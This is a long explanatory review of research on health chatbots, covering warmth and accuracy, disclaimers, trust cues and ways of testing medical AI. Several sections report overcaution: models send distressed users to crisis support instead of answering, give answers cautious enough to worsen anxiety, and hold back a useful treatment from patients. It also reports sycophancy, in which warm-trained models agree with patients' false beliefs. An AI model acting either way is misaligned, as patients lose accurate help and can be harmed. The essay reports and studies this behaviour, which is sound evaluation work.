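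The web summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives a medical example. When someone asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models explain that this is a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

The gap between warm and original models also depended on how users wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when Ibrahim and colleagues added an expression of sadness to the question. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when a message combined a wrong belief with an emotion. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken views sycophancy. An ordinary message from a patient, such as "I've been so low lately, and I think this headache is just a migraine," may contain both an emotion and a false belief.

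The original models also made more errors when users stated wrong beliefs, so a neutral tone doesn't remove the problem. Other researchers have begun to study it in medical settings. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) tests diagnosis with graded patient beliefs, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examines what in a conversation leads a model to give in, and *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) considers caregivers who speak for a patient. A caregiver's mistaken belief could harm a patient who never shared it.

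Standard tests might not reveal the damage. Except for the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that relied on such tests could make its chatbot friendlier and release it without noticing that it gives worse answers to unhappy patients.

### Is warmth really to blame?

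Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so the retraining itself, rather than warmth, might have caused the loss of accuracy. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as their originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. But cold replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth, and the researchers did not train a comparison group on the replies in their original tone.

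Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that group. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On the two medical tests, the tone made almost no difference:

| Model | Medical test | Before retraining | Original tone | Warm tone |
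|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Exam questions | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama | Reasoning | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen | Exam questions | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen | Reasoning | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| DeepSeek | Exam questions | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| DeepSeek | Reasoning | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Averaged over the six rows, scores fell by 6.3 points after retraining with the original tone and by 7.0 points after retraining with the warm tone. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the drop came from training on casual conversations that had little in common with the tests. When they used a smaller set of examples that matched the tests better, warm training changed the medical scores by −6 to +4 points.

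This seriously challenges the claim that warmth itself makes models worse at medicine. The result may not hold for larger models, because Shi and colleagues retrained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and small models seem to lose general ability more easily. They also didn't test the models trained in the original tone on emotional messages, where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects. All the models in both studies are older than those patients use now.

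Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth can lower quality. When they told one Llama model to be warm in all its replies, its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. Unsuitable training data can't explain the drop, because they didn't retrain the model. However, the same instruction raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, so the effects of telling a model to be warm are hard to predict.

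Constant warmth may also make models more likely to contradict, under pressure, what they otherwise give as true. Scores on a test of this consistency fell for all three models after warm training on the better-matched examples, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. Models trained to vary their tone, with a professional manner for medical questions and warmth for emotional support, scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has only 125 questions, but the result fits the finding that warm models agree with users' false beliefs.

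A patient's distress can also lower the accuracy of a model that hasn't been modified to be warm. In another of Shi and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29% when the question came with an emotional remark. The model sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering the question. A hospital should therefore test the exact version of a chatbot that patients will use, including its personality, and write some of the test questions as a frightened patient would.

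### How much extra trust would make up for the errors?

Suppose that warmth raises an agent's error rate by 60%, the average relative increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found. As in the earlier examples, following right advice does 1 unit of good and following wrong advice does 5 units of harm. The last column shows how much more of the agent's advice patients would have to follow to make up for the extra errors.

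| Right before | Right after | Net benefit per 100 pieces followed, before | Net benefit per 100 pieces followed, after | Extra advice patients must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.8% | 88 | 81 | 9% |
| 94% | 90.4% | 64 | 42 | 51% |
| 90% | 84% | 40 | 4 | 900% |
| 80% | 68% | −20 | −92 | No amount is enough |

With a very accurate agent, a friendly manner could be worth some loss of accuracy, because patients would need to follow only slightly more of its advice to make up for the loss. At 94% accuracy, they would need to follow 50% more, which is impossible if they already follow more than two-thirds of it. With the least accurate agent, warmth does harm both by adding errors and by making people more likely to act on them.

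Designers may be able to avoid the trade-off by keeping the friendly wording separate from the medical advice. For example, clinicians could approve the medical content, and the software could add a greeting and an expression of sympathy without rewriting it. The friendliness would then not make the advice worse, although patients would still trust the advice more than its content justified. This approach is easiest for emergencies and common questions, where prewritten answers are practical, and much harder in a long conversation about several illnesses.

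### People with dementia

Human-like design raises a different problem when a patient may not understand that the human-like qualities are designed. *Embodied Conversational Agents* (Aylett, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned app called AMPER, in which an animated character tells stories to help someone with Alzheimer's disease reminisce with a carer. People the team consulted wanted the character to look friendly and trustworthy, and one suggestion was to model it on a trusted figure such as David Attenborough. The team asked whether designing for trust in this way would give a false impression of sentience.

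Robots can only imitate feelings, so Malcolm Fisk, who spoke about robot companions for older people at a robotics conference in 2022, thinks any companionship a person finds in one can "only be founded on deception." Aylett and colleagues share some of his concerns about companions, which companies can use to make people dependent and to profit from their data.

Aylett and colleagues reply that a human-like character need not deceive anybody. Following the psychologist Herbert Clark, they regard such agents as depictions of people, like characters in a play. A theatre audience can weep for a character while knowing that she doesn't exist, and adults don't think they are deceiving a child by giving her a soft toy to talk to. Users could suspend disbelief in the same way and enjoy the character's company without thinking it is alive. They cite earlier work by Bickmore in which people engaged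 more with an agent that told human life stories as its own, and did not seem to feel deceived.

This is a good answer for most users, and it fits Li and colleagues' finding that people can respond to an agent socially without judging it to be human. But to suspend disbelief, a person must know that she is watching a fiction and be able to stop. Dementia can take away both. A woman may understand on Monday that the character is a program and believe on Thursday that it is a friend who visits her. Her carer's explanation at the start doesn't help if she has forgotten it.

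Aylett and colleagues accept much of this. They write that belief and suspension of disbelief may work very differently for vulnerable users, and that a user may shift from one to the other over time. They would not give the character an invented past, offer it as a companion, or have it encourage people to reveal sensitive information. They also want trust questionnaires to cover make-believe, because existing ones don't distinguish users who are pretending from users who are mistaken.

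Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that human carers too often need white lies or misdirection with people who have dementia, and ask whether robots should use them to limit distress. For example, a nurse might avoid telling a widow yet again that her husband has died. The nurse can judge whether the lie is kind that day, and she has to answer for it. Allowing her to do this doesn't settle whether a company may design a machine to seem alive to everyone who uses it.

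The danger, as with a chatbot that writes "I care", is that the patient may expect the agent to come to her aid. Carers could check by occasionally asking her who would come if she fell.

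## Do warnings and stated limits protect patients?

A designer might use a warning, such as "I'm not a doctor" or "I can't judge chest pain", to counter a friendly manner that makes patients trust wrong advice. But a warning that makes patients less likely to follow any of the agent's advice also leads them to ignore some correct advice. To protect patients who use a good agent, a warning has to reduce their reliance on wrong advice more than their reliance on correct advice.

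The more often the agent is right, the more a warning must reduce how often patients follow wrong advice relative to right advice. Suppose a warning lowers the share of right advice that patients follow by r percentage points and the share of wrong advice they follow by w. If p is again the share of advice that is right, b is the gain from following right advice and h is the loss from following wrong advice, the warning helps only if w/r is greater than pb/((1 − p)h).

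That threshold rises as agents improve, so a warning that puts patients off right and wrong advice equally becomes harder to justify. With b at 1 and h at 5, the threshold is 0.8 for an agent that is right 80% of the time, 3.1 at 94% and 9.8 at 98%. Following all of the first agent's advice does patients more harm than good, so even a warning that put them off both equally would help. A warning about the last agent helps only if the share of wrong advice patients follow falls by almost ten percentage points for every point that the share of right advice they follow falls.

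A warning can help patients tell wrong answers from right ones if it appears mainly on wrong answers, or if it prompts them to check and they can catch the errors themselves. A warning on every answer can only work in the second way, so patients need something to check the answers against.

### An official voice among health workers

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. It compared speaking styles, not warnings, but one style had the effect a warning is supposed to have.

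The researchers interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, all women, with an average of 15 years' experience. None had used a chatbot based on a large language model. Each woman saw pictures of WhatsApp conversations in which a health worker asked a question and a chatbot answered, then said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the answers were wrong.

The four chatbots differed in name, picture and wording. One was neutral and gave only the answer. The second said what most health workers in the area did, the third told a story about a colleague, and the fourth spoke for the health department and cited its guidelines. Some questions had clear answers, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine. In the ambiguous cases, the workers' training supplied an answer that was hard to carry out, such as when a woman wanted to give birth in a health facility but her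 family resisted.

| Style | Clear cases: right advice followed | Clear cases: wrong advice followed | Ambiguous cases: right advice followed | Ambiguous cases: wrong advice followed | Comparisons in which workers preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% | 22 of 61 |
| What most colleagues do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% | 36 of 61 |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 53 of 61 |
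| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% | 11 of 61 |

Across all four styles, the workers followed 84.7% of the right advice and 58.7% of the wrong advice in clear cases. They were about 1.4 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, although the odds ratio was 3.90. In ambiguous cases the odds ratio was higher, at 4.94, yet they followed 61.7% of the wrong advice, slightly more than in clear cases.

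The differences between styles matter more. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and people follow its advice at the rates for clear cases. With the health-department style, 100 pieces of advice would produce a net benefit of 63. With the colleague's story, they would produce a net harm of 30. But workers liked the story best, so a company that chose the most popular style would have picked the one whose wrong advice they almost always followed. They liked the health-department style least, and one said that chatbot felt "like it was checking me instead of helping me".

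The official style's figures come from few judgements. The percentages imply that workers accepted two of the 25 wrong answers they saw in this style, compared with 18 of 33 in the neutral style. That is a big difference, but the true acceptance rate for the official style could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. The researchers also assigned questions at random without balancing them perfectly across styles, so the official chatbot may have made more of the obvious mistakes.

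In interviews, workers said the formal tone made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew. One said she "knew the right answer already" and noticed the mistake because she slowed down. But these workers were trained, and a patient who slows down may have nothing to compare the advice with.

An authoritative voice may make patients more trusting. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) had lay people in urban India compare two chatbots. Max sounded like a doctor and recommended medicines that guidelines advise against, while Verity declined to prescribe them. People found Max more credible, and one participant said their own doctor always gives antibiotics for a fever. Max also offered the treatment people expected, so its manner may only partly explain its credibility. These participants judged advice by what their doctors usually did,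 which didn't protect them when their doctors also departed from the guidelines.

### A warning about professional limits

In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that a chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or emergency care. They asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and where to get help. They randomly assigned 192 students to each of four descriptions of the chatbot, which included the warning, a promise to protect personal information, both or neither. The students then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

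| Message | Calibrated trust | Would use it for limited support | Over-reliance risk | Would seek professional help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| Privacy promise | 3.55 | 3.66 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| Warning about limits | 3.49 | 3.48 | 2.66 | 3.77 |
| Both | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.42 | 3.96 |

The warning alone lowered the risk score by 0.44 points and raised the intention to seek help by 0.43. It also made students slightly more willing to use the chatbot. If patients respond the same way, a designer can state an agent's limits without discouraging people from using it. The privacy promise alone did little to reduce over-reliance, but calibrated trust was highest when students read both messages.

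The students answered questions about an imaginary chatbot and received no advice, so their trust couldn't be compared with the quality of a real one. "Calibrated trust" here means agreeing that the chatbot seems useful within limits. To measure over-reliance, the students were asked whether they might follow the chatbot without checking with a professional or put off getting help. Someone who has just read that a chatbot can't replace a professional can easily tell which answer is sensible.

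Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern judgements and intentions, not behaviour. Behaviour can differ from both, as it did for the parents in the HPV vaccine trial. A student might agree in a questionnaire that she would call a counsellor, then keep talking to a chatbot when she is in distress at night. To measure behaviour, the researchers suggest recording whether users of a working chatbot open its links to professional help.

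### Disclaimers on every answer

General disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions based on people's online searches. They counted answers that said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

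*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit of newer models, found more disclaimers, but only on mental health. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models, with each case written from the point of view of a clinician, a carer or the patient. Disclaimers appeared in 14% of the answers to patients and carers, but rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%. The rates for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models were also 2% or less. The higher overall figure doesn't show that disclaimers are becoming more common again, because the earlier study also found more of them on mental health than on most subjects. Both teams queried the models directly, so they would have missed any permanent notice that an app displays beside the conversation.

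It's unclear whether patients lose much when disclaimers disappear. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold didn't significantly change how much people said it influenced them. But people rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are weak evidence. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one had more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

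### Warnings tied to the case

Patients could better tell which answers to doubt if warnings appeared only when a mistake was likely or dangerous. Models have targeted their warnings this way to some extent with medical images. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. But with written questions, models were less likely to include a disclaimer in an emergency (4.8%) than when discussing ordinary symptoms and treatment (14.1%).

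*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, found that people's decisions depended on the direction of the AI's recommendation, not its accuracy. It recommends prompting users to think about why their first guess might be wrong, and reminding them to seek professional care before the AI confidently confirms that guess. This is sensible because a patient whose guess has been confirmed has little reason to check it, but the study did not test these prompts.

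Highlighting important passages doesn't seem to be enough to protect patients. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 338 students and 563 online workers, in which people saw hospital discharge instructions beside an AI-written version. Some of the AI versions contained errors in three places. Printing key passages in bold had no significant effect on trust. People trusted the accurate versions more, but those who habitually depended on AI were less sensitive to the errors, even with the original text next to them, so warnings may be least effective for the patients who most need them.

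### Uncertainty scores and links to sources

A chatbot can also show how uncertain its answers are. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

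Links let people check an answer themselves rather than rely on a judgement about it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links with 308 people, using difficult general-knowledge questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Some answers came with three links, and some with an explanation. The table combines the two experiments and shows the share of answers people accepted with and without each feature.

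| Experiment | Feature added | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncertainty score for the whole answer | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Score for each reasoning step | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Score for each word | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Links, with no explanation | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
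| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Links, with an explanation | 78% → 80% | 83% → 77% |

None of the uncertainty scores made people accept fewer wrong answers. Scores for each word made them agree with the AI more overall. Scores for each reasoning step had little effect on agreement, but the estimated share of questions on which people opened a link fell from 56% to 32%. People seem to have relied on these scores instead of checking. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

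One likely reason is that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the scores didn't identify the wrong answers well enough. A better score might help more. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the same project, an experiment with 5,151 people found that confidence labels and sources slightly affected first impressions,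 but the effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. Patients often never learn this, so they may act on their first impression. On medical questions, participants were sceptical whichever label they saw.

Links worked better than uncertainty scores, because people shown links accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened them could discover a mistake in the answer. In comments afterwards, 45 people said they had rejected an answer because its sources contradicted it. Others trusted answers more simply because they had links. That can be dangerous if a source appears to support a mistake, as in the test where a supporting citation made physicians far less likely to resist wrong advice. Patients cannot open a spoken reference, such as the one Robin gives at Erasmus MC.

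The benefit would probably be smaller for patients. Chatbots usually explain their answers, and when wrong answers came with both an explanation and links, people still accepted 77% of them. People opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions, though that is far more than the 1% in the browsing study that Jaidka and Cai cite. A patient who does open a medical page may not understand it well enough to notice that it contradicts the chatbot.

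### Advice to see a clinician

Chatbots now give this advice almost routinely, at least on mental health. Flathers and colleagues found it in 95% of answers to patients and carers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians about the same cases. These figures may be too high, because an AI model did the counting. In a sample of answers that people also checked, the model found the advice in 85% and the people found it in 74%.

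Even a chatbot with a high average rate of referral can fail to refer a patient who most needs it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 400 real conversations, 100 from each of four countries in the Global South. It rated 128 of them as high-risk, and in 56 of those ChatGPT did not refer the user to a professional or to urgent care when it should have. Only one researcher labelled the risks, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

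Chatbots also recommend care that patients don't need. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. Since it also missed about half the emergencies, a patient can learn little from its advice to seek care about whether she is ill.

A referral could still protect patients from wrong advice by leading them to a clinician who can correct it. To test this, researchers would have to record who contacts a clinician and whether the clinician catches the mistake. These studies recorded what chatbots wrote, and the students in the mental health experiment reported only what they intended to do.

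### What caution costs

Patients may stop reading a warning they see every time. If an agent is right 95% of the time and warns patients on every answer, 19 of every 20 warnings accompany correct advice. A patient who has ignored the first 19 without harm has learned to ignore the next. Todkar suspects this already happens with AI disclaimers, but his survey took under ten minutes and couldn't show whether people's attention fades over months.

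*Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that overly cautious answers can harm some patients by worsening health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Such answers may encourage people to keep checking their symptoms or have unnecessary tests, and a fear of contamination may keep others away from a clinic they need to visit. In one example, doctors had judged a user's chest pain benign more than 20 times. Telling that person to see a doctor again might worsen the user's anxiety, although the same advice could save someone with a new pain. The paper's test had only 21 questions, written with help from two people with experience of the disorder, so it can't show how common the problem is.

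Patients may also leave a cautious chatbot for a more confident one. In urban India, people often saw advice to rest as doing nothing, and one asked why they should take time off work only to be told to go home. A patient who gives up on the cautious chatbot and turns to the confident one gets worse advice than if the first had explained more persuasively why rest was enough.

Finally, a cautious chatbot may leave out a useful treatment, and a patient who never hears of it can't ask her doctor about it. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked what the models would recommend, without mentioning medicines, the drug appeared in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medicines, the figure rose to 79%. The models usually told patients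 and carers to discuss the drug with a prescriber and rarely gave a dose, which is reasonable.

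## What evidence shows that an agent deserves trust?

Designers who put trustworthiness first need a way to show that an agent is trustworthy without asking patients whether they trust it, because a friendlier tone can improve patients' opinions while the advice stays the same or gets worse. Without such a method, neither the designers nor a hospital thinking of buying the agent can know whether it deserves trust.

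A good score on medical exam questions is the weakest evidence that an agent deserves trust. The evidence gets stronger with simulated cases, then experiments in which members of the public use the agent, then use by real patients while doctors check its decisions, and finally long-term monitoring of patients' outcomes. Stronger evidence takes longer to collect and exposes more people to the agent's mistakes, so developers normally start with the quicker, safer tests.

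### Exam questions

Language models now do so well on medical exams that the scores barely distinguish one model from another. The people who write the questions have also already done much of a doctor's work by choosing the relevant facts and, in a multiple-choice exam, listing the possible answers. A patient with a headache doesn't know which facts matter and has no list of answers to choose from.

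Andrew Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when they used it. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reports the large trial in which chatbots didn't improve people's decisions. For comparison, they collected 236 exam questions on the same conditions as the trial's scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it for the matching scenario got the right answer.

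Correct exam answers can also depend on incidental details. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites tests in which 94% of models' correct answers became wrong when researchers varied the questions. Researchers design such tests to expose weaknesses, so ordinary patients wouldn't encounter errors at that rate. Exams are still useful for rejecting agents that score poorly, but a high score justifies only further testing.

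### Simulated cases

In a simulated case, the agent has to find the relevant facts itself. Microsoft published the best-known recent study of this kind in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The hard cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

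| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% correct | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% |

These results are impressive, but the size of the lead on the hard cases depends on which physicians were tested and what resources they had. Physicians did much better when they could look things up. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier version of the study, in which they had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues and diagnosed only 19.9% of the cases. They were also generalists working alone, while a specialist or a team would usually handle such difficult cases. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system led by 33 points on those, compared with 47 on the hard cases.

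The score also applies only to the version of the system tested. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, so a hospital that ran the same software with a cheaper model couldn't assume the system would get 83% of hard cases right.

For patients, the simulation's main weakness is that the simulated patient answers whatever MAI-DxO asks. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or stop replying. MAI-DxO can also order a scan, while a chatbot on a patient's phone can only suggest one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be much more informative.

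A diagnostic score also treats all mistakes alike, though some are harmless and others are fatal. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test that measures potential harm instead. They took 100 cases based on real questions that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9, according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

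An AI system can fail this test by recommending a harmful action or leaving out an important one. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In the latest version of the study, they tested 20 recent language models and four AI tools designed for clinicians. Depending on the system, following its recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The tools for clinicians, which search medical articles and guidelines before answering, did best.

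More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Patients can't easily spot these, because an answer that leaves out a vital test can read just as well as a complete one. A patient might doubt the claim that "heartburn is never dangerous," but she has no reason to notice that an answer omits a blood test she has never heard of.

The same study shows why an agent's error rate needs a comparison. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than with any system tested. For someone with no access to a specialist, even a flawed system might be an improvement. But a doctor had already decided that these patients' problems deserved a specialist's opinion. Most people who ask a chatbot about a cough would recover without any advice, so doing nothing would be much safer for them.

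NOHARM has other limits as evidence about patients. Its questions come from doctors, who know what to report. An AI model graded the answers, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The model's grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might have supplied anyway, though a patient probably wouldn't.

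Wu and colleagues also used an AI model to generate variations of each case, and specialists chose ten that changed the description but not the right treatment. Every model did worse on these, though the clinicians' tools were less affected than general models. A developer who tests only one wording of each case will therefore overestimate how well any of these models performs.

### Members of the public using the agent

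Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person should consider.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use, mostly internet search. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. The researchers collected 600 responses for each group. For comparison, they gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

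| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, which had no chatbot, chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

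#### Where the conversations failed

The conversations lost information in both directions. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. One reason is that people left things out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

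People then failed to use much of what the models told them. When a relevant condition came up in the conversation, at most about half of them included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. The conditions that people listed afterwards were right 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

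The models caused some of the failures. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line, though the participants were in Britain. The two volunteers who got opposite advice about the same dangerous headache were also in this trial. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, which gave the model little chance to raise anything else. One person held back information to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

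These results suggest that more medical knowledge alone would hardly have helped. If the models had named a relevant condition every time they saw the full scenario, but people had still left out and ignored as much information, the share of people who named one would have risen from 34.5% to about 36%. A model that asked better questions and recommended one clear course of action might have helped a lot.

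By contrast, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, even with all the facts, so perfect communication would have raised people's scores by only about 12 points. A developer therefore needs both the agent's score when tested alone and its users' score to know what to repair.

#### Can software stand in for the patients?

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new version of a chatbot is expensive, so developers often use another language model to play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far better than the human participants. They also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

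The simulation's averages were too high, but the more serious problem is that it could hardly show which scenarios give people trouble. Scores for simulated patients were weakly related to real people's choice of action and unrelated to whether they named the right conditions. A company could therefore fix every failure it found with simulated patients and still miss the ones that real patients encounter.

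#### What the trial shows about current chatbots

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old, so its percentages are poor estimates of how well people would do with a chatbot released this year. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing details. But the participants were healthy people acting out scenarios with common conditions, and a patient who is frightened or in pain might describe her symptoms less clearly.

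Some evidence suggests that people using a newer model still do worse than the model does alone. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 American physicians could use GPT-5.4, other tools of their choice or only conventional references to plan treatment for the NOHARM cases. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, unlike those of the public in Bean's trial. But physicians who used AI still scored lower than the leading models did alone, mainly because they left out good recommendations the AI had given them. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced better plans than either the physicians' or the model's alone.

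These were doctors working on difficult consultations, so the size of the gap doesn't transfer to patients. But if doctors overlook good advice from a strong model, a developer can't assume that patients will use it well.

Developers have to test the patient and the agent together. The participants should resemble the people who will use the agent, including those who read poorly or have little experience with computers. They should use the exact version that patients will get, and the researchers should compare their decisions with those of similar people who use whatever they would have used without the agent. An agent that is right 95% of the time in a laboratory isn't fit to advise patients at home if they do no better with it than with a search engine.

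### Use by patients under supervision

Utah now allows companies to collect evidence of what happens when patients take the prescribed medicine, which experiments with invented symptoms can't provide. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. A patient confirms her identity, consents, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. The system then chooses from a list of pre-approved treatments. It can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

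Supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes by itself, and physicians review every case afterwards until it has reached 500 patients. From then on, they check only a sample.

Accounts differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each of the early prescriptions, and a weekly sample at the end. In ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company promises two independent physicians at the start and, at the end, a monthly review of 10% of prescriptions and a review of every case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

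#### What no errors in 100 patients can prove

Suppose the system makes a serious error with probability q for each patient, and errors are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n patients is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If none are seen, the 95% upper confidence bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

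| Patients with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors this would mean among 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A perfect result in the first 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of one serious error in every 33 patients. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from this record. That is probably an acceptable basis for moving to the next stage if the agent chooses acne creams, since serious harm is unlikely even when the choice is wrong, but it would be a very poor one if the agent decides whether chest pain can wait.

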